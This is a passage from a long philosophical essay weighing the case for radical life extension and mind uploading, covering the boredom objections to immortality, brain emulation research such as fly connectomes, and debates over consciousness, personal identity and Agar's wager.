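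A thought experiment by the philosopher Jeff McMahan makes the second possibility easier to take seriously. In it, you are twenty and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A cure would give you about sixty more years, which you can safely predict will be happy, but would also change your personality. You would hate the sports you now love, lose touch with your closest friends and work on projects that seem bizarre to you today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

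Categorical desires are much like final goals about the future, so Williams was in effect arguing that premise 1 eventually fails for every human being. His argument does not extend to every possible agent. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It would never run out of digits, and its designers need not have made it capable of boredom.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer defends the appeal of endless life for human beings too. In a 1994 paper, which Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises, he objected that Williams seemed to treat all pleasures as self-exhausting. People want a self-exhausting pleasure, such as climbing Mount Everest, only once or a few times. Other pleasures are repeatable. People can go on enjoying a favourite song if they leave enough time between hearings, though they will come to hate it if they play it on a loop.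 In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer borrows Kierkegaard's comparison with a farmer who rotates crops. Fischer would study physics for a few days, then walk by a stream, have dinner with a friend and practise the piano, and return to physics refreshed. He sees no reason why this would have to stop working.

Fischer also argued, with Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, that some projects have no end. A person who wants to read every novel will never finish, because other people keep writing them. Shelly Kagan answers that a project can lose its appeal without being complete. After billions of great paintings, the next one would be new, but not in a way that still excites anyone. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this is implausible for love and friendship. They think it would be absurd to say that after a certain number of close relationships, another one could add nothing to a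 life.

Forgetting might also prevent boredom. Christopher Belshaw points out that someone who is bored by a twentieth performance of *Hamlet* must remember a good deal of the other nineteen. An immortal with an ordinary memory could return to old books and find them fresh. This assumes that the immortal's mental powers stay much as they are now, but the astronomer wants to enlarge hers. With a better memory she would lose this protection, though she might edit her capacity for boredom instead, as Moravec expected uploads to do. Roy Perrett objects that a life of endless forgetting would be meaningless even if it never felt dull, because the person would keep losing track of her progress.

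Sophie-Grace Chappell responds to the worry about becoming someone else by noting that a person's projects need not all end together. They can overlap like the threads in a rope, so that each stage of a long life has reasons to care about the next. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. David Benatar's objection to Williams is harder to answer. Small children have almost none of the desires they will have as adults, so Williams's reasoning seems to imply that they have no reason to grow up. If they do have a reason to become very different adults, a 30-year-old may also have a reason to become a very different person by 330.

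Boredom would also matter less to someone whose main goal concerns other people. Thaddeus Metz imagines that Mother Teresa was bored throughout her work with the poor, and argues that her life would still have been significant because of the people she helped. The founder of the famine charity could say the same of herself. If her goal is for people to eat, her boredom is a drawback, but a decisive one only if it stops her from doing the work.

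Fischer goes further and argues that even a life without projects could be worth choosing. A passenger on a long flight with nothing to read but the airline magazine may be very bored, but would not want the plane to explode. Fischer grants that boredom could become so extreme that death would be better, but he doubts that it must and asks for "at least a few million years" to find out.

Niagara University's *Noted Philosopher Discusses Pros and Cons of Living Forever* (2024) reports a talk in which Fischer distinguished radical life extension from true immortality. The instrumental argument needs only radical life extension. Even if Williams was right, he showed at most that a person's reasons to go on living eventually run out, and the astronomer could use every year before then. The argument would be weaker if that point came as early as it did for Elina, but a character in a play is poor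 evidence of how soon real people would get bored. Stephen Cave and Fischer continue the dispute at book length in *Should You Choose to Live Forever*. Cave argues against immortality, citing overpopulation and social injustice as well as boredom. An agent that cared about the people harmed by overpopulation and injustice would have to count both as drawbacks under premise 7.

### Treating ageing in a biological body

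If doctors could hold everyone's risk of death at its level at age 26, a 26-year-old could expect to live about 1,000 more years instead of 54, without changing substrate. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, implies about 590 years for men and 1,560 for women. No existing treatment comes close to achieving this, but one that did would leave the brain in place, so it would raise fewer doubts about premises 4 to 6 than uploading does.

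The treatment would have to stop the *rise* in the risk of death. Because the risk doubles about every eight years, a drug that halved it at every age would add only about eight years of life. A 68-year-old on the drug would have roughly the same risk as a 60-year-old today. Once the rise had stopped, accidents and violence would cause a much larger share of the remaining deaths, and societies can reduce those deaths too. Fewer deaths from unintentional injuries contributed most to the increase in American life expectancy between 2023 and 2024, according to Arias and colleagues. If the total risk fell to that of a ten-year-old, a person's chance of surviving 1,000 years would rise from 37 percent to about 91 percent.

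Whether uploading would still be worth the danger depends on how long the goal takes. Suppose again that the operation has a one in ten chance of killing the patient, and that a successful upload with copies is almost certain to last for centuries. An unageing person with a 0.1 percent risk of dying each year has about a 90 percent chance of surviving the next 105 years, about the same as her chance of surviving the operation. For a shorter project, she should keep her body if longevity is her only concern. For a 300-year project, her chance of surviving to the end in her body is 74 percent, so the operation looks better.

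A treatment for ageing would also remove much of her reason to hurry, because she could wait for the operation to become safer. If its risk fell from 10 percent to 5 percent within ten years, an unageing person who waited would have a 99 percent chance of living that long and then a 95 percent chance of surviving the operation. Her overall chance would be 94 percent, compared with 90 percent if she went ahead today. An ordinary 80-year-old has only about a 44 percent chance of reaching 90, so waiting would reduce her overall chance to about 42 percent.

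## Speed, copying and repair on a different substrate

An astronomer who never aged would still think with neurons and have only one brain. People who favour a different substrate hope to remove both limits. *Announcement* (2026), by Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that works on brain emulation, describes a successful upload as "free from illness and death", editable, and able to run faster than real time.

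Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages of digital agents over biological ones, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) discusses many of the same advantages. Some of them follow from the physics of electronics, while others depend on software that nobody has written.

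### Speed, size and memory

Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most. Processors that communicate by light can send them about 2.5 million times faster. Signal speed also limits how large a mind can be. Bostrom calculates that if a signal has to cross the brain and return within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain could fill at most 0.11 cubic metres, a ball about 60 centimetres across, whereas an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet.

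A mind could not take full advantage of both that size and its speed. If it thought 1,000 times faster than a human, a signal delay of 10 milliseconds would feel like 10 seconds. To make the delay feel like 10 milliseconds again, the mind would have to shrink from about 1,000 kilometres across to about one kilometre.

Raw switching rates overstate how much faster an emulated brain could run. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is 10 million times faster. Eon Systems puts the gap at a billion times. But these figures compare one neuron with one electronic component, and a computer needs many operations to imitate a neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, estimates that emulating a single mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million operations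 for each second of its activity. A processor that did one operation per cycle could therefore run one neuron about 500 to 7,000 times faster than real time. Real processors do more than one operation per cycle, but they also share their time among many neurons and wait for data from memory. Physics allows a large speed-up, but its size depends on how many operations the emulation needs. An AI that does not imitate neurons could avoid most of this overhead.

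Computers can also be much larger than brains. A skull has to fit through a birth canal and the body has to feed the brain, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Sotala expects extra parallel processors to let a mind follow more trains of thought, even where they could not make it think faster. But sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours, so extra hardware is of little use unless the mind is organised to use it.

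Much the same is true of memory. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, and Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone holds. More storage is easy to buy, but nobody yet knows how to connect it to a human mind so that the astronomer could think about fifty galaxies as easily as she now thinks about four.

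### Waiting for the world

Suppose a project takes the astronomer ten years, eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for telescope time, deliveries and other people's replies. If she thought 1,000 times faster, the thinking would take about three days, but the waiting would still take two years. She would finish the project only about five times faster.

Let *w* be the share of the project she spends waiting and *s* the number of times faster she thinks. Then

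speed-up = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

For her project this is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.0008), or 4.98. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which gives how much faster a program runs with extra processors when only part of its work can be split among them.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinks 10 times faster | Thinks 1,000 times faster | Thinks 1 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times sooner | 2.0 | 2.0 |
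| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Past a certain point, shortening the wait would save her more time than thinking faster. At ten times normal speed, her project takes 2.8 years. Raising her speed from ten times to 1,000 times would save another 0.8 years, but a second telescope that halved the wait would save a year. This is another case under premise 7 in which a tool helps more than a redesign.

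The formula assumes that she works on the same project at every speed. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. The astronomer could likewise study each night's data a thousand times more thoroughly, or she might switch to theoretical questions, which involve less waiting. If she did neither, the two years of waiting would feel to her like 2,000, unless she paused or slowed herself down.

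Waiting would also limit how quickly fast minds could make themselves faster. Digital researchers might design a new computer in an afternoon, but they would still have to wait for it to be built.

### Copying, editing and sharing skills

A human spends nine months in the womb and then takes two or three decades to become a productive adult. A digital mind could produce a trained adult copy of itself in the time it takes to copy a file, provided there was a computer to run it. Like making the backups that protect an upload from accidents, this is possible because the mind is software, and it requires no understanding of how the mind works.

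It is less certain whether the copies would work well together. Bostrom expects that a "copy clan" with a shared goal would avoid most of the conflicts that trouble human groups, but Sotala thinks copies of an ordinary person might cooperate no better than people do now. For example, two copies of the astronomer would both want to know how the first galaxies formed, but they might compete to live with her husband.

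Editing a digital mind is mechanically as easy as editing a file, but knowing which changes would help is much harder. Bostrom suggests adding neurons to one area of an emulated brain, or making them more excitable, to see what happens. The potential gain is large, because better algorithms can matter more than faster hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from hardware and about 43,000 from better algorithms. But programmers understood what those algorithms were for. If human intelligence turns out to be a large collection of special tricks, improving it could be slow.

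The most interesting edits would give a mind new specialised parts, though no one knows how to build them. People see a face effortlessly but struggle with geometry because the brain has dedicated machinery that handles vision unconsciously. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a "codic cortex", which would let a mind perceive the structure of a computer program as directly as people perceive colour. A similar part could sift astronomical data before it reached an astronomer's slow conscious thought, which better eyes alone could not do.

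Digital minds might also pass skills to one another as files. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI that pool their memories every hour, so each knows what the others have learned. This works only if the minds store what they know in the same format. Brains do not, and he says that the first generation of emulations could not easily swap memories. Those emulations would have to learn a skill such as playing the piano by practising.

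### What the new body would cost

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time would take about 100 trillion operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One of the best current chips can perform that many operations, but it would take four to seven of them to provide the memory. If a human neuron needed no more memory than a mouse neuron, a human brain of 86 billion neurons would need about 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips. Each draws a kilowatt or more under heavy load, so the upload could use more than 200,000 times as much power as the brain it replaced.

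That figure is very rough and could fall a lot, since engineers designed these chips for other work. Running the upload 1,000 times faster would take about 1,000 times the power, though each thought would use no more energy.

An upload would also depend on other people in ways that a biological person does not. A person can eat almost anywhere, and small wounds heal by themselves. An upload needs steady electricity, replacement chips, and someone or something to install them. Unless it owns the computer it runs on, the owner could switch it off, edit it or run copies without its consent, and a backup offers no protection if the owner controls that too. The law might treat an upload as the original person and let it keep her property, or it might treat the upload as a file.

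Forste pointed out in 1997 that uploading only swaps one physical body for another. If so, choosing a substrate is like choosing between two machines, and anyone considering uploading should compare what each needs to keep running.

### What brain emulation would require

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation does so by reproducing the original's inner causes at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

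By this standard, some projects with ambitious names are not attempts at uploading. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. These scans cannot pick out single neurons, so the model will not be a copy of any person, though it may have medical or scientific uses.

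An emulation requires three things:

- **A scan of the brain's structure.** Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a job known as proofreading. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which.
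- **A model of how each part behaves.** The map does not show how strongly a neuron responds to a signal or how its connections change with learning. Researchers try to work this out by recording neurons in living animals. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in a young zebrafish, but only about 1 percent in a mouse.
- **Enough computing power, and a body.** The computer has to hold the model in memory, move signals between chips quickly enough, and connect the whole thing to a real or virtual body.

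The step from structure to behaviour is the hardest to plan for. Scientists can study a dead brain for as long as they like, but they can record neural activity only while the brain is alive, and physical limits may prevent them from ever recording every neuron in a large brain at once. They would have to infer how a human neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn the rules for doing this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to mammals.

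### Maps of flies and mice

In 1986 scientists published the first map of a whole nervous system, from a worm with 302 neurons. The largest nervous systems mapped in full since then belong to fruit flies. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the whole central nervous system of a male fly, with 166,691 neurons. Seven microscopes took images for 13 months, and proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which marked the map's formal publication in September 2026, calls it the largest brain map to date.

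Even this map has gaps. The software detected about 312 million connections, but only about 40 percent have both ends on neurons that the team had proofread. The rest have at least one end on a loose fragment. The map is good enough for studying most circuits, but someone who wanted to be copied might want a more complete one.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest detailed map of one covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole, and contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, AI has since cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging.

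The largest human brain sample at this level of detail is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Researchers fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Proofreading a whole human brain by hand at the fly project's rate would take more than 20 million person-years. Storing the images would take at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes, before compression. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

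### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company announced that it had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the system uses a model of about 140,000 neurons, which Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, had already built with other scientists from a female fly's connectome. A taste or a speck of virtual dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the model. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body and uses it to steer the virtual fly. This cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

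Eon acknowledged the limits of its program, which uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a real fly's brain. The team manually set how strongly those few neurons affect movement, and separate software, already trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The program largely lacks learning, hormones and states such as hunger.

The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team responded with an experiment that was also a joke. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected the 302 neurons of a worm to the body of a virtual fly and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, although a worm has no legs, so good walking does not show that the right brain controls the body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu himself saying of the company's fly that "this is not a full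 blown copy".

The experiment also has a weakness. Worms crawl by producing a rhythm, and one reviewer pointed out that the network might have used a genuine worm rhythm to walk. Other reviewers asked for a version with random wiring, to see whether the worm's connections mattered at all. Eon's fly needs the same check. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports emulation research, has called for agreed tests of success. A convincing test would compare the model's inner activity with a real animal's and check whether both react the same way when someone silences a particular neuron.

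Copying a mind may also require copying more than the brain. A map of a fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026, suggests that local circuits in the body share control of behaviour (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). An upload of the brain alone would need some substitute for these circuits.

### Mandelbaum's doubts

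In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that even a better map of the connectome would leave out much of what makes a mind the way it is. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine can change how a neuron fires, or switch a whole circuit on or off, while the wiring stays the same. In the worm, they affect every neuron and every connection. Hormones from outside the brain also matter. A drug can make a person calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering her connectome.

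His argument then becomes a dilemma. If a wiring map is enough, emulation is a huge but manageable engineering project. If it is not, the copy must include finer detail, perhaps down to single molecules, and the project may become impossible in practice. It would also lose its main attraction, that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it. If consciousness requires living tissue, software could not produce it at any level of detail.

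Emulation researchers largely accept the first half of this. Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal emulation to include interacting chemical signals, diverse types of cell, and connections that grow and disappear. No existing model comes close to meeting all their conditions. Eon's fly illustrates Mandelbaum's complaint, since it responds to sugar the same way whether or not it has just eaten.

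The second half is less secure, because a program could include more detail than a wiring map without copying every molecule. It might track the level of dopamine in each small region, for instance, much as a weather forecast tracks air pressure without following each molecule of air. Experiments would have to show whether that is enough, and the work on small animals should begin to do so.

Mandelbaum also doubts that uploads would want anything. He argues that desire seems to involve feeling, so an upload without feelings might have no desires and would then be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to direct. The instrumental argument would not apply to an agent without goals. But if the emulated brain included the systems that drive a person to seek food or knowledge, it would presumably seek them too, whether or not it felt anything. A partial failure seems a more realistic danger,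 since an upload might keep all of the astronomer's memories but lose her motivation to use them.

### What an upload would gain at once

If the emulation succeeded anyway, the astronomer would stop ageing on the first day. She could store backups, make copies of herself and pause while she waited for the telescope. Sotala describes how, without any redesign, an upload could also save a snapshot of itself when fresh and restart from it whenever it grew tired. The restarted upload would not remember the day's work, so this would suit tasks whose results it could write down.

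Speeding her up would also require no understanding of how her brain worked, because the computer would speed up every part of it together. But it would require better hardware. Simulating a mammal's brain in real time already strains existing machines, and early uploads might well be slower than people. At a tenth of normal speed, the astronomer's ten-year project would take her 82 years.

Someone would have to understand the emulated brain well enough to redesign it before an upload could gain a larger working memory, new specialised parts, freedom from human biases or the ability to exchange skills. These changes might be easier for an AI, because its makers could build it to be easy to modify and let it read its own design documents, which an upload would not have.

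An upload could still modify itself by trial and error. Sotala describes an upload that makes thousands of copies of itself, gives each a different change, tests them for a long time and keeps the best. Speed would help, because at 1,000 times the normal rate all the copies, including those that turned out badly, could live through ten years in less than four days, which is long enough for many slow side effects to appear.

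## Whether the agent itself would survive the change

The upload would have the speed, the backups and the extra memory. Premise 4 concerns whether the astronomer would be there to enjoy them, and it requires that whatever she values in her own existence survive the change.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious, so that it felt like something to be that upload, and whether it would be the same person as the original. Showing that an upload was conscious would not show that it was the same person. If the astronomer had a perfect twin, the twin would be conscious too, but killing the astronomer would still end her life. Wang (2026) concludes that uploading is hopeless either way, because survival would be meaningless if the upload were unconscious, and a conscious upload's experiences would belong to somebody else.

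### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

According to functionalists, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers defends a view of this kind with a thought experiment. A tiny robot attaches itself to one of the astronomer's neurons, learns how the neuron responds to every signal, and takes over its job. It then moves on to the next neuron, and continues until all of them have been replaced. Because each replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, she behaves just as she would have without the change, and still says she is conscious if she said so before.

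Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or remain throughout. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a rich inner life and none. If it faded, she might at some stage see in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. She would still reason perfectly well but be badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that she would stay fully conscious. A computer with the same organisation as her brain should then be conscious too.

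Chalmers thinks consciousness depends only on how a system is organised, so a simulation that preserved a brain's organisation would also preserve its consciousness. A common objection is that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Chalmers agrees about rain, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer also depends only on organisation.

In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen responds to the argument by appealing to vagueness. Just as nobody can name the exact hair whose loss makes a man bald, there may be a stretch of replacements during which it is neither true nor false that the astronomer is conscious. His response also assumes that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure, so that it does not break down piece by piece. He considers his reliance on this assumption the response's greatest weakness.

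### The case for living matter

In the 2025 paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably occurs only in living things, though perhaps not in all of them. He argues against *computational functionalism*, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness.

A digital computer follows a list of steps, and only their order affects the result. In a brain, exact timing may matter as well. Brains also have electric fields that vary continuously and chemicals that drift between cells. A computer can approximate these processes but usually cannot reproduce them exactly. Other biological functions, such as digestion, require a particular material, so no program can perform them. If consciousness depends on any of these features, even an excellent program might lack it. Seth does not rule out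 a conscious machine, but he suspects that it would have to be much more like a living thing than today's computers are.

The philosopher Ned Block made a related case in a 2025 article, "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?", and discussed the question on the podcast Mindscape in January 2026. He separates a *role*, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its *realizer*, the mechanism that produces the pattern. A wind-up watch and a quartz watch both tell the time because they share a role, but only the wind-up watch needs winding, because its mechanism is different. Computational functionalists assume that consciousness depends on the role, as telling the time does, and Block thinks this assumption is premature. Observing people and animals cannot settle whether consciousness depends on the role or the mechanism, because every creature that we confidently regard as conscious has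 both the role and a living mechanism.

Functionalists reply that nobody knows how neurons produce experience either. Chalmers admits that how silicon could do it is a mystery, but he sees no difference between silicon and neurons that would explain why only neurons could. Functionalists can also answer Seth's point about exactness by noting that brains are noisy. A simulation whose errors were smaller than that noise might differ from the astronomer no more than she differs from herself from one day to the next.

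That reply does not answer Block's point, because if consciousness depends on the mechanism, matching behaviour does not prove that an upload is conscious. The case for a conscious upload then depends on how absurd it would be for the astronomer to lose her inner life without noticing. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, thinks this could happen. He compares her to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies forgotten names. The patient probably knows about the assistant, but the astronomer would not know about hers, and nothing would alert her to the loss because she could still do everything she used to do. Asking finished uploads would not settle the question, since they would sincerely say they were conscious whether or not they were.

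Agar also suggests that speed might be a danger. The brain's fastest work, such as keeping a person upright, is unconscious. If consciousness cannot exist above a certain speed, an upload that thought a million times faster than a human would not be conscious. The upload could avoid this by running slowly, but it would then give up one of its main reasons for uploading.

Expert opinion does not remove the doubt. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent by 2100. Their predictions were about AI systems, and an upload resembles a human brain far more closely than most AI does. Even so, someone deciding whether to upload could not reasonably treat the chance of failure as zero.

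### Two arguments about identity

Suppose the upload would be conscious. Chalmers then gives two arguments about *destructive uploading*, in which the scan destroys the original brain.

In the first argument, technicians upload a man called Dave and leave his brain intact, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the one with a claim to Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave seems to be a copy. If the scan had destroyed Dave's brain instead, DigiDave would be exactly the same. If he is not Dave in the first case, it is hard to see why he would be Dave in the second, so Dave would have died.

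In the second argument, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. After one month he is surely still Dave, and no later step seems large enough to kill him, so he is still Dave at the end. Anyone who denies this must say that one of these small replacements kills him. If the surgeons work in smaller steps, the fatal one might replace a single neuron, yet people survive losing neurons all the time. The surgeons could also work faster, finishing in hours or even seconds, and there is no obvious speed at which the procedure becomes fatal. At the limit they replace everything at once, which is destructive uploading, so Dave survives that too.

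The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about the same operation, so at least one of them must contain a mistake. The conclusions differ because destructive uploading resembles both of the cases the arguments start from. Technicians build the new mind from scratch, as they would a copy, but Dave has only one successor, who takes over where he left off, as in gradual replacement.

One way to resist the first is the *closest-continuer* theory, on which Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave otherwise. But then DigiDave's identity depends on whether someone in another room destroyed the original brain. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to treat the harmless scan as dividing one person into two.

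He thinks a pessimist's best answer to the second argument is that the intermediate stages matter. If owners replace a ship's planks one at a time, it arguably remains the same ship, even if they finish within days. A new ship built to the same plan is a replica. Similarly, gradual replacement might preserve Dave even though instant replacement would not. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends this middle position as rational, against critics who think that either both methods preserve the person or neither does.

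Chalmers leans towards optimism. He would happily accept a gradual upload but would hesitate before a destructive one. Other philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt her from new matter, and 31 percent thought she would die.

Destructive uploading may well become available to the astronomer before gradual replacement, which offers her a better chance of survival. Existing methods of mapping a brain in fine detail involve slicing up a dead one. Gradual replacement would require tiny machines that could imitate living neurons from inside her head.

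### Parfit on what matters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about identity. In one of his cases, surgeons divide a woman's brain in two and put each half into a different body. Two people wake up with her memories. She cannot be identical to both, since they are different people, and nothing makes her one rather than the other. Yet if only one half had worked, most people would say that she had survived. It would be strange if the other half working too made the outcome as bad as death.

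Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* explains that, on his view, what matters is that someone in the future is psychologically continuous with the present self. Memories, intentions and character must continue, with earlier states causing later ones. Both BioDave and DigiDave could then preserve everything that matters in Dave's survival, although they would still have to settle who owns his property.

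Parfit's view makes premise 4 easier to satisfy, because the premise concerns only what the agent *values* in its own existence. An agent that values its memories and projects might get everything it wants from an upload that is not strictly identical to it. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, reaches a similar position by distinguishing a type from its tokens, as a novel differs from its printed copies. He grants that uploading destroys the token, this particular person, but thinks preserving the type may be worth that loss. The astronomer need not accept either argument if she cares that *she* sees the first galaxies.

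Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are much more pessimistic. They object that an uploaded person could be on an operating table in Australia at one moment and in an American computer the next, without passing through any place in between, and objects do not normally move like that. Chalmers replies that some do, such as a university that moves to another town by decree. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because a university's location is partly a matter of convention, and few people think a decree could determine whether they survive.

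Corabi and Schneider raise the same objection to gradual uploading, because they think there would still be a sudden jump when the computer assembled its data and the new mind began to run. Chalmers replies that they misunderstand the procedure, since each new part would work alongside the remaining neurons from the start. Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, technicians could continue that stream in two places, but one person cannot be in two places at once. This is another case of division, though, and the same problem arises in Parfit's surgical example, which involves no computer.

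Interviewed by Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider called the result of a brain scan a "digital doppelganger" at best. She warned that someone who replaced too much of her brain with chips might unintentionally kill herself. Schneider would prefer slow biological enhancements for herself, but she said that if she had a brain tumour and only a month to live, she might try the chips and hope to be lucky.

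### Searle's Wager

Agar turns this kind of reasoning into a general argument about what a person should do while she is unsure whether she would survive uploading, a question he leaves open. He calls it Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book for answering questions in Chinese. By matching the symbols to the rules, he gives perfect answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer running a program does not understand anything either. Kurzweil, by contrast, expects uploads to think and feel.

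A person offered an upload has two options, and either man may be right:

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you and is conscious | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay biological** | A. You live, with whatever enhancements a living brain allows, but miss the greater ones | B. You live, with the same enhancements, and escape death |
| **Upload and destroy the brain** | C. You live, with a far greater intellect and no disease | D. You die, and an unconscious machine replaces you |

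In Agar's example, you are 80 percent confident that Kurzweil is right. You could defend his view vigorously in a debate, but uploading would mean accepting a 20 percent chance of death. Agar argues that even a smaller chance would make uploading irrational, because uploading is much worse than staying biological if Kurzweil is wrong and not much better if he is right.

The first reason is that the typical candidate for uploading would have far more to lose than people do now. Agar borrows the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's prediction that medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than people live them. Agar expects this to happen before uploading becomes possible, because uploading would require a complete understanding of the brain. The typical candidate would then be a healthy person with perhaps a thousand years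 ahead of her. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone dying of cancer, who has little to lose.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the second reason. Let staying biological be worth 100, whoever is right, and let death be worth 0. If *p* is your confidence in Kurzweil and *V* is the value of a successful upload, you should upload when

*p* × *V* > 100

*V* must be more than 125 at 80 percent confidence, about 105 at 95 percent, and 200 at 50 percent. At 80 percent confidence, a cancer patient whose remaining life was worth only 2 on the same scale would need *V* to be more than 2.5.

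A value of 125 is a low threshold for an upload that could think thousands or millions of times faster than a person, so the risk of death alone is not enough to support the wager. Agar also has to show that these enormous gains would increase the value of life by less than a quarter for the person choosing.

Agar supports this with a choice between two lottery tickets, one with a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and the other with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. On average each pays $100,000, but most people would prefer the first, because $1 million already buys most of the things they want. Modest enhancements would likewise let people live much longer, avoid disease, learn languages easily and play better bridge. Agar thinks few of our present desires need anything more, and he fears that radical enhancement might stop us caring about the people we love.

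The lottery makes his case look stronger than it is, because the second ticket is a hundred times less likely to win and its prize would have to be worth a hundred times as much. An upload with an 80 percent chance of success has to be worth only a quarter more than staying. A bridge player may not gain that much from uploading, but the astronomer would. In the original example, she expected to get 50 percent of the way to her goal as she was and 80 percent with a successful redesign. If she has to see the result herself, she needs to be more than 62.5 percent confident of surviving as a conscious person. If she could get 75 percent of the way by joining the telescope team instead, she would need to be about 94 percent confident.

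Moderate doubts can also combine into a serious one. Suppose she is 80 percent confident that the upload would be conscious and, if it were, 80 percent confident that it would be her. Her combined confidence is 64 percent, barely enough to justify uploading even without the telescope team. The one-in-ten risk of dying in the operation then reduces her chance of success to about 58 percent, so she should stay as she is.

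### Replies to the wager

In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2011) objected to a remark in Agar's earlier book which implied that any chance of death above zero was enough reason to refuse uploading. Nobody could live by that rule, because almost everything people do, including crossing the road, carries some chance of death. According to a summary from IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technology, Levy also argues that the rule would exclude the brain implants Agar welcomes, because replacing even one part of a brain might end consciousness. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to kill than Agar supposes.

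John Danaher (2014), in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?*, reports that Agar accepted that the wager needs a substantial risk. But Agar argued that the risk is substantial because intelligent people with the same evidence and no ulterior motive disagree about whether machines can think. Anyone in such a disagreement should take seriously the possibility that her opponents are right. Agar imagines an all-knowing being who offers a small cash prize if your main philosophical beliefs are true and death if they are false. He is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not bet his life on it.

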